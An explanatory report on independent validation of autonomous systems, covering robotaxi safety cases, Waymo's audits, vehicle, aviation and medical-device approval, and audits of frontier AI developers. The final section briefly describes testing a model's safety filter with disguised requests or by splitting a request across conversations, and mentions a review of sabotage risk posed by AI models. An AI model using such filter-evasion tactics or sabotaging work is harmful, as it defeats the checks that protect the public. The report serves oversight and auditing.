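# Independent Validation of Complex Autonomous Systems

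## What independent validation is and the case for it

In independent validation, someone other than a system's maker checks whether the system is safe enough for its real use. The practice developed around military and space software. It now also covers autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, such as driverless cars, diagnostic programs and AI agents. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, prefer the phrase "highly automated systems", meaning systems that analyse data, reach a decision by algorithm and then act on it automatically, with real consequences for society.

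Supporters say that outside checks make complex autonomous systems safer and give the public good reason to trust them. Whether either claim holds depends a great deal on the type of check, who carries it out and how much access they have.

### A robotaxi from first tests to accident

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Its engineers require the car to stop for a pedestrian on a marked crossing, by day or night, at any speed up to 50 kilometres an hour. They push a dummy across a test-track crossing several thousand times and count the stops. This is verification, which checks that a system meets a stated requirement. The car can pass and still be unfit for the city, because people there also step out between parked cars, wheel bicycles across four lanes and run for buses. Validation checks whether the system is fit for real use, including whether the stated requirement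 was the right one.

Official definitions do not quite agree on that last part. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, has published a standard on the subject, IEEE 1012, since 1986. The current edition, IEEE (2025), ties verification to requirements and validation to "intended use and user needs". An earlier edition, IEEE (2005), also called for checking whether the requirements themselves were correct and complete. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines validation more narrowly, as confirming that a product is plausibly fit for some future use by showing that it meets "specified requirements". Someone working from that text could approve the taxi without considering parked cars, unless somebody had written a broader requirement. The distinction between verification and validation often disappears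 in everyday work. The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* observed in 1993 that software practitioners had stopped trying to separate the two.

Before launch, the company lets a laboratory measure how often the car brakes hard for no reason. The laboratory reports the rate but doesn't judge whether it is acceptable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this evaluation, their term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency, similarly explain that a test produces information, but somebody still has to decide whether the product is good enough.

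An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a report. The taxi company's auditors might read maintenance logs, sit with the remote staff who help stuck cars, and compare what they see with the company's own safety rules. They can find problems that driving the car around the track would not reveal. For this reason, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, want auditors to follow the whole development process. For example, tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so readers learn almost nothing from being told that a taxi was "audited" unless they know the criteria.

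Next, an authorised body certifies the taxi by formally stating that it meets a standard. The company may also have written a safety case, an argument with evidence that the car is safe enough for this city. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for a statement by a third party and call the maker's own statement a "declaration". Neither is a legal guarantee. The certifier can repeat its checks later, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This matters for a car whose software changes every few weeks. A certificate covers only what its standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a buyer learns nothing about a coffee pot's heating element from a standard for the safety of its cord.

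If an autonomous taxi hits a cyclist at night some months into service, investigators start from that failure and work backwards. Falco and colleagues stress that this takes more than downloading a data logger. Investigators must also collect witness testimony and forensic evidence, examine them alongside the recordings, and work out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. The investigation also tests the earlier checks. Verification failed if the company had a requirement about cyclists at night and the car did not meet it, whereas validation failed if nobody had thought to write one.

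### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's stake in what is being checked. The taxi company's own test team carries out first-party checks, as does a consultant the company hires and controls. A ride-hailing firm that tests the cars before buying them carries out a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in them. A third party is neither maker nor buyer. ISO/IEC list regulators as second parties because they represent users, whereas Brundage and colleagues count tests by government AI institutes as third-party work.

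Being outside the company is only part of independence. IEEE distinguishes three parameters:

- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or separately test any that they share. If the taxi's makers and checkers use the same simulator, and it renders rain badly, both will miss the same fault.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without asking the developers' permission.
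- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls the budget, so that nobody can starve the check of money when the project runs late.

In its 2004 edition of the standard, IEEE graded five common arrangements on these parameters.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, reporting outside the development side | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
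| Modified | A separate team under the lead contractor that also manages development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, attending the developers' own reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

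Regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement when a software error could kill people. The grades are judgements, and the one for the modified arrangement looks generous. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that in this arrangement the same organisation directs and funds both the checkers and the developers.

US Air Force representatives told the same committee that the further a checking team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. The integrated arrangement gives up some technical independence to shorten that delay.

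ISO/IEC distinguish independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that the taxi company doesn't control may still lack impartiality because it hopes for another contract. Bogen considers who decides which systems evaluators may examine, what they may ask and whether their findings are published. By these criteria, an outside firm that cannot choose its questions or publish its answers has little independence, whatever its legal status.

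### What the checker may see

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, a checker can only give a system inputs and see its outputs. For the taxi, that means staging scenes on a track or in a simulator and watching how the car drives.

White-box access also lets the checker see the system's internal workings. In a system built by machine learning, these are mostly weights, which are numbers set during training rather than rules that someone wrote and a reader could follow. A checker who has the weights can calculate how a small change in the camera image would alter the car's decision, and can use this to search for a change that makes it miss a pedestrian instead of guessing. The checker can also train the system further to see whether it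 has dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues call partial access to the internals "grey-box". They also describe letting the checker run any analysis on the system without being able to copy its weights, which would ease makers' worries about theft.

Access to a system's weights does not substitute for access to documents and people. Casper and colleagues coin the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, source code, design records and the results of the maker's own tests, and Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. If the taxi's training footage contained hardly any cyclists at night, a checker could find that out quickly from the footage but might search for a long time with only the weights.

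Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Casper and colleagues argue that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box checker must guess which ones matter, and that a developer who knows the test cases can patch the behaviour on those cases without fixing the flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, it works whatever the system's internal design, and querying an AI system many times is easy. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which seems too strong, since they cover only the queries that somebody thought to make. IEEE listed the same weakness for ordinary software two decades ago, noting that a black-box test misses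 a latent error that never shows in the outputs. The two positions are still compatible, because black-box access can be the minimum for every audit even if a rigorous audit needs more. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had only black-box access.

### Where the idea came from

Military and space programmes developed the practice on conventional software. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write the software for its Trident submarines and a separate laboratory check it. NASA used two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, to check Space Shuttle flight software that other contractors had developed. The National Research Council convened a committee in January 1992 to review that process. In 1993 NASA set up a permanent programme for independent verification and validation, now in Fairmont, West Virginia.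 NASA traces the programme to the Council's recommendations and to the presidential commission on the Challenger accident.

*SWE-141*, a rule in NASA's software handbook, requires managers to arrange such a check for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than a billion dollars and for certain smaller projects with important payloads. A project that meets the criteria but does not receive programme funding must pay for the check itself or obtain a formal waiver. NASA's facility does the work unless the agency approves another provider.

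NASA's software validation, the classic example of independent validation, is not a third-party check in ISO/IEC's sense. When a contractor writes the software, NASA is an expert buyer that can demand the source code and refuse to fly. Robotaxi passengers have none of that power, so applying the practice to products used by the public requires someone to act on the users' behalf.

### The 2021 proposal for independent audit

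Falco and colleagues, who came from government, industry and universities in six countries, proposed a way to do this modeled on financial auditing, in which outside accountants check a company's books against common rules and investors rely on the result. They would turn existing laws, guidelines and good practice into audit rules, each with a yes-or-no answer, and build the audit around three principles: assessments, audit trail and adherence.

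Assessment starts before the system goes into use. The taxi company would list what could go wrong, rank each harm by probability and severity, and record what it had done about each one. For features that engineers understand well, Falco and colleagues recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design has some property. Nobody can list every situation a taxi will meet, though, so they also call for stress tests. The assessment has to continue after launch, because the assumptions behind a learned model go out of date.

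The audit trail is similar to a flight recorder. The car would log enough about its actions and surroundings for analysts to reconstruct a crash or a near miss. Falco and colleagues want to require companies to publish these records in anonymous form. That goes beyond aviation, where disclosing an individual incident is voluntary and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data.

They use "adherence" to mean following the rules of each place and industry. They suggest a national oversight board for each sector, with local chapters, so that Nevada, for example, could add its own requirements for driverless vehicles. They accept that this would create more regulators but think the gain in agility justifies it.

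Falco and colleagues name insurers, courts and government agencies as enforcers. An insurer could refuse to cover a taxi fleet that has not been audited. It would have its own reason to want an audit, because if a garage knocks a sensor out of line while repairing a flat tyre and a crash follows, only a good record will show who caused it. A court might decide that reasonable care requires a "guardian driver" in the front seat, and hold a company liable for leaving the seat empty. Agencies could fine or close companies that do not comply, or reward audits through the tax system.

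The framework was a proposal, and its benefits were predictions by its designers. In the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits*, Shneiderman said it would "require testing and refinement". Two weaknesses are clear even before testing. First, yes-or-no rules suit verification much better than validation, where the rule itself may be wrong. Second, rules become outdated. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT's underlying models changed and it gained image features in under a year, and judge that an audit standard fitted to its first version would have been quite inadequate by the end of 2023. They would prefer a standing board that keeps revising the methods.

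### Five premises

This proposal and later ones rest on an argument with five premises. The claim about trust needs all five, while the claim about safety depends most directly on outsiders finding faults and someone then acting on them.

Makers have an interest in a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can ship. NASA's milder concern is that developers may misjudge their own work without knowing it. However, an auditor whom the maker pays, or who needs the maker's goodwill to gain access, may soon have much the same interest in a favourable result.

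**The public cannot check whether these systems are safe.** A passenger learns almost nothing about rare crashes from a few uneventful rides. Brundage and colleagues think publishing more information would only partly help, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. But the public cannot check the auditor either, so an audit may only replace the need to trust the company with the need to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors".

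**Outsiders can find faults that makers miss or hide.** The Air Force told the National Research Council's committee that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. Both reports describe successes and don't count the faults the outsiders missed. One objection is that outsiders know the system less well than its makers and see only what the makers show them.

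**Findings change what people do.** Bogen observes that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessments tacitly assume this, but that ideas about what would make a company act differ widely. An audit might work even before it finds anything. The Air Force believed that developers were more careful simply because a capable team was checking their work. But if no insurer, court or agency will act on the report, a company can ignore the findings and launch on the planned date.

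Independent validation can help public trust follow a system's real quality. Falco and colleagues expect people to have more confidence in autonomous systems once they know the risks and have assurance that the systems work as intended. That confidence is useful only if it matches the system's trustworthiness, rising for good systems and falling for bad ones. A certificate from a shallow audit may reassure people as much as one from a thorough audit, in which case the companies with the most to hide gain the most from it.

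## What is checked before a vehicle, aircraft or medical device is approved

The rules for approving cars, aircraft and medical devices are public, so anyone can look up what a reviewer must examine before approval. But the rules are poor evidence of how well the reviews work, because a requirement to review the brakes does not show that the reviewer understood the brakes. Published audits are somewhat better evidence because they record what someone actually did, but the audited company often writes the public account.

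### How a safety case works

Most of the recent rules and proposals for driverless vehicles require the maker to write a safety case. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition and describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, builds its own safety case.

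A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. The conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the job and surroundings to which the other three parts apply.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its car will stop for any pedestrian who steps into its lane, on dry city streets, by day, at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The company argues that the car can detect a person far enough ahead to stop. At that speed the car covers about 14 metres a second. If the computer takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it travels 7 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, so it needs 21 metres to stop. Its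 evidence is track tests in which the car always detected a dummy at 25 metres or more.

These figures are invented, but an assessor could check a good deal with them on paper. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The stopping distance would then grow to 31 metres, and the same tests would no longer support the claim. The company would have to improve the car's sensors or keep the taxi off wet roads. The second option would require evidence that the car can recognise rain and pull over safely.

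The assessor might also ask about someone who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. The car's sensors cannot detect a person behind the van, so the 25-metre detection range does not help. The argument needs a further claim, perhaps that the car slows to 30 kilometres an hour beside parked vans and can stop from that speed in about 9 metres. But the assessor cannot tell from the office whether the track tests were realistic or whether the cars in service run the software that the company tested.

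A real safety case branches into many such claims. The top claim is usually that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this idea through the industry's standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that fails. ISO 21448 adds situations where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a working camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at night.

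Koopman and Widen consider these definitions too narrow for driverless cars. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. A car that stops when it meets something it cannot handle may avoid a crash but still block a fire engine, and a safety case that covers only crashes would omit this problem. Koopman and Widen also want the definition of safety to cover how a car stays within its conditions of use, since it has no driver to decide, for example, that the fog is too thick.

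A company writing the case for its own product may collect mostly favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this worry, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and answer it with a credibility check. The check asks sensible questions, but Waymo's own employees carry it out. They review whether each criterion is reasonable, whether the argument contains fallacies, whether the evidence is rigorous and covers enough situations, and whether staff do what the documents describe.

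### What UL 4600 requires of an assessor

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must address. The standard covers the vehicle and any infrastructure, maintenance and support services that its safety depends on. It leaves out the risks that arise when a human driver supervises the system, and it requires little on information security beyond a plan. Its lists of "prompt elements" name topics the design team has to consider, and UL expects teams to add their own. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

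The UL standard has no pass mark. When UL published the first edition, The Robot Report noted that it contained no performance criteria and no benchmarks for road tests. For some claims, the standard does specify the type of evidence required. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from a draft. A manufacturer who claims that the car perceives its surroundings acceptably must at least report how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The manufacturer chooses how to run the tests. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means in it.

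UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. In the robotaxi example, the assessor would check that the case addresses wet roads and that the claim about them can be traced to an actual test report. Experts within the development team, who are not independent, make the detailed technical judgement in a separate self-assessment.

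Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the assessor may be an employee of the company, which puts the minimum close to what IEEE calls internal checking. The company may also hire a third party. In either case, Koopman explains, the assessment report states how far the company conformed to the standard but leaves out the contents of the safety case, which the company does not have to show anyone.

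### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited two of Waymo's programmes over several months. The details come from Waymo, which announced the results.

TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors read the policy documents, including those on writing claims, choosing evidence and running the whole process, and interviewed staff to check whether they followed the policies consistently. They compared Waymo's process with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on safety cases and similar arguments, and a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

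The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a human agent gives the car extra information about its surroundings when it cannot interpret a situation, while the car keeps control of the driving. The auditors examined training and working practices, watched the operation on site for several days, and compared what they saw with another AVSC guide. Waymo reported that both programmes conformed.

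These were audits of procedures. Waymo mentions no test drives or simulations, and does not report that TÜV SÜD recalculated any estimate of crash risk. It also does not list any shortcomings or disclose who paid for the audits. The audits are reasonable evidence that Waymo has rules for building a safety case and that its staff follow them. They are only weak evidence that the car is safe, because a company can follow a good procedure for linking claims to evidence and still rely on misleading evidence.

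TÜV SÜD had examined driving more directly in an earlier review of Waymo's work with police and fire crews. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. These tests are evidence of how the car drives, but only in the staged scenes. In July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator was still calling on self-driving companies in general to stop their cars from interfering with first responders.

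### Waymo's own criteria for release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria by which Waymo decides whether a new version of its driving system may go on the road. Six of them concern how the car drives:

- Collision avoidance: how the system performs, when another road user creates the danger, against a benchmark such as a model of an attentive human driver.
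- Predicted collision risk: estimated crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against an adjusted human rate.
- Impeded progress: how often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic.
- Rules of the road: scores in set scenarios, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation.
- Vulnerable road users: how the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
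- High severity: how well it handles situations that could cause serious injury, and how often Waymo's staff discover new ones.

The remaining criteria are system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management and field safety. They mostly concern whether staff have found the hazards and bugs, ranked them and dealt with them.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the evidence for the first criterion. Waymo runs the candidate software through a set of simulated scenarios, records collisions and serious injuries in each, and compares the combined results with its acceptance criteria. Anyone validating the driving itself would have to examine this testing, for instance by checking whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. By Waymo's account, the 2025 audits covered only how it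 manages the safety case that relies on this testing.

Three tiers of Waymo staff decide on a release. The owner of each method reports on it, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or refuses. The board can also limit a release by excluding driving in thick fog, capping the fleet's mileage, shifting miles from one city to another or rolling the software out gradually. The final weighing is qualitative. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a release.

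Waymo publishes no numerical targets for its twelve criteria, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the criteria to reach their own verdict, and must look at results such as Waymo's crash record, which a later section examines. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study with developers at several companies, likewise found no single criterion for deciding when a driving system has had enough testing. Developers combined requirements, mileage, benchmarks and engineering judgement, and one stressed how hard it was to know when road testing had gone on long enough.

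### Who gives permission to drive

The main legal routes differ in who decides before the public gets in.

| Route | Who decides | What the maker provides |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The maker | Its own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards |
| UN and EU type approval | A national authority, advised by a technical service | Documents on the safety concept and safety management, and a vehicle to test |
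| Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport | Evidence that the vehicle drives itself safely and legally, and a company to answer for its driving |

In the United States, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a declaration, since no third party is involved. The standards consist of tests for specific features, and Koopman and Widen note that they mostly concern conventional vehicles. A robotaxi can meet all of them without anyone in government examining how it drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can investigate afterwards and force a recall if it finds a breach of the standards or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

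Tesla, for example, certified its Cybercab, which lacks traditional controls, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data and processes behind that certification, including whether Tesla had decided for itself that some standards did not apply to such a car. Companies can instead apply for an exemption, as Amazon's Zoox did successfully in the summer of 2026. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who thought the agency had made clear through the Zoox case that it expected developers to apply for exemptions.

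NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, with tests to measure them, before the end of President Trump's term (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). The agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for a manual brake pedal. If both efforts succeed, federal rules will cover how vehicles drive for the first time, but makers will presumably still certify themselves.

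Congress has considered requiring safety cases for autonomous vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft that the House discussed in January 2026 would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo had proposed much the same to the Department of Transportation in 2021, as a first step. A House panel advanced the bill in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

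A separate transport bill covers driverless trucks and buses. Makers would have to show through a safety case that the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, only a committee had approved the bill, by 62 to 2. It was still not law in November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged the next Congress to abandon it.

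Under the type approval system in UN and EU rules, someone other than the maker must approve a vehicle before it can go on the road. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) describes a process in which the maker applies, an assessor tests the vehicle and advises, and a public authority decides. The assessor, which UN rules call a technical service, should be independent of both the maker and the authority. In the United States, according to the paper, one party often acts as both applicant and assessor. TÜV SÜD works as a technical service in Europe, where its findings can go to an authority that can refuse approval. Its audits of Waymo had no such legal role.

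The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires documents as well as driving tests because the systems are so complex. The manufacturer must show that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk in relevant traffic situations throughout the system's life, and must have a safety management system. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the manufacturer first uses its safety case to decide whether the vehicle is ready, then gives the case to the authority, which makes its own decision. Regulators may publish accepted ways to show compliance, but manufacturers may propose others.

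Both the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) calls this a minor weakness, because neither text clearly explains how to handle anything beyond net accident statistics. Someone could follow both and still have no agreed way to judge how much it matters when a vehicle blocks a fire engine. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

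Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation decision to ordinary type approval. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The Act also allows inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services under permits before that.

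### How aviation software is assured

Aircraft makers have to account for their software in much finer detail. They usually follow DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011 and regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The maker first works out what would happen if the software failed. This sets the software's level, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software has 71 objectives to meet, and level D software has 26.

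The core of the method is tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must never use reverse thrust in the air. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the software block reverse thrust unless the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle. They break this into more detailed requirements, write code for each, and write tests from the requirements. They also record links in both directions between the requirements, code and tests, so that they can find requirements with missing code or tests and code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

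Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For reverse thrust, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels condition false, and one with only the throttle condition false. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. This makes thorough testing practical but leaves most combinations untested.

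DO-178C requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A. Independence here means that someone other than the author does the check, so a colleague can do it. For outside scrutiny, the aviation authority's specialists review plans and sample records at several stages, or the authority delegates this work to company staff. A later section on failed approvals covers this delegation.

All this is verification. Tracing can show that the code blocks reverse thrust exactly as the requirement states, but not that the requirement covers a landing on a flooded runway where the wheels skim the water. A separate process for the whole aircraft has to check that. Tracing also works less well for machine learning, because nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement.

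### How medical devices are assessed

The EU leaves much of the assessment of medical devices to notified bodies, which are private organisations, such as TÜV SÜD, that member states authorise. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers of most of the lowest-risk devices declare conformity themselves, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a higher class. It goes into the highest class if a wrong answer could lead to death or irreversible harm.

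The maker of a program for finding collapsed lungs in X-rays would choose a notified body and pay its fees. The notified body audits the company's quality management on site and reads the technical file, which includes the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evidence that the program does what its maker claims. For devices in the middle classes, it may read the files for only a sample of the company's products. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it. The notified body must then carry out surveillance audits at least once a year and an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

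The notified body's assessment goes further than TÜV SÜD's 2025 audits of Waymo because it covers evidence about the product as well as the company's procedures. However, the company being assessed is also the notified body's customer, which is partly why state authorities supervise notified bodies.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, decides whether to approve a medical device. Most medical devices that use AI have reached the market through its 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of the X-ray program, for example, might submit a study of how many collapsed lungs the program caught and how many false alarms it raised, alongside the figures for an older program. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket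 approval, which requires the maker to give reasonable assurance, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

FDA reviewers generally judge the maker's data and do not run the program on patients' scans themselves. They can demand more data or refuse. The 510(k) comparison shows only whether the new program is about as good as the old one, and the old one may have entered the market by the same kind of comparison.

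### Updates after approval

Approval of one version of a driving system soon says little about the version in use unless someone checks the changes.

US federal law does not require a company to get approval before updating its driving software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* states that the company reviews safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles the same way it reviewed its first release, but this is a policy the company could change. If an update has a safety defect, the law treats the repair as a recall. A filing with NHTSA lists 3,067 Waymo vehicles that were already on the road with software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025, which could cause them to drive past stopped school buses.

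The SELF DRIVE Act would move some checks to before sale by requiring makers to complete a safety case for every version of a driving system, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. States can also act on changes in where and how the cars operate. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating domain for Waymo, which then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the expansion.

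UN Regulation 156, which the EU also applies, requires a carmaker to have a system for managing software updates, and the approval authority assesses that system. The maker must record which software each vehicle runs and judge for itself whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker needs an extension of the approval before sending the update out.

In aviation, engineers use trace links between requirements, code and tests to find everything a change affects, then repeat the relevant checks. The aviation authority must approve any change that could appreciably affect airworthiness. EU medical device makers must likewise submit significant changes to their notified body before putting the changed device on the market.

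Since a change in the law in 2022, a company that expects to keep changing its software can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. The maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if it misses no more collapsed lungs than before. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, and it runs the tests and decides whether each new version has passed. Any change outside the plan may need a new application.

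## What is checked in companies that build advanced AI

Unlike the maker of a driverless taxi, who can list the streets where it will run, the maker of a general-purpose AI model can't list all its uses. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on someone's computer, and the company may change it within weeks of a check. The rules for checking frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are newer than those for cars and aircraft and leave far more for the company and its auditor to decide.

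### Behaviour, claims and controls

Suppose a developer says that criminals cannot use its model to write working attack software because a filter blocks such requests. A tester can check the model's behaviour by sending thousands of disguised requests and counting how many get through. An auditor can check the claim by asking for the developer's evidence, since the company may have tested the filter only with clumsy requests that any filter would catch. The auditor can also check the organisation's controls by finding out who can switch the filter off, who has to approve that, and whether staff follow the rule when an important customer complains.

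Most outside checks so far concern how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that in a few such collaborations, developers gave government testers internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. This text can help a tester tell whether a model failed a hacking task because the task was too hard or because the model refused halfway through. The institute and the developer Anthropic have also used OpenMined's software to try out a secure computing arrangement that protects both the company's model and the institute's tests, but so far only on small systems that are not in production.

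METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR started from Anthropic's argument and had to judge whether the evidence supported it.

Outsiders seldom check an organisation's controls. The clearest current example of such a check is a legal duty that starts in 2028, when auditors in Illinois must begin assessing large developers' internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

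Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a true finding about one model can mislead people about what wasn't checked. In the filter example, the public model might have the filter while a version built for one customer lacks it. The company might loosen the filter a week after the audit. The model might refuse to write an attack in one conversation but supply the pieces across several. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the filter, and at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

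This wider view is harder to standardise. Anyone with the same access can repeat a test of the filter, whereas two auditors could interview the same staff and form different opinions of the company's safety culture.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. A company audited at a high level may still be unsafe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

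| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Limited. Finds glaring problems if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; safety cases, training logs and incident records; interviews across the company | Moderate. Finds carelessness and selective reporting, but not skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
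| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | High. Finds most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware and visits at short notice | Very high. Holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit might find no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more patient tester might still get such help from it, and the finding provides almost no information about the company's other models.

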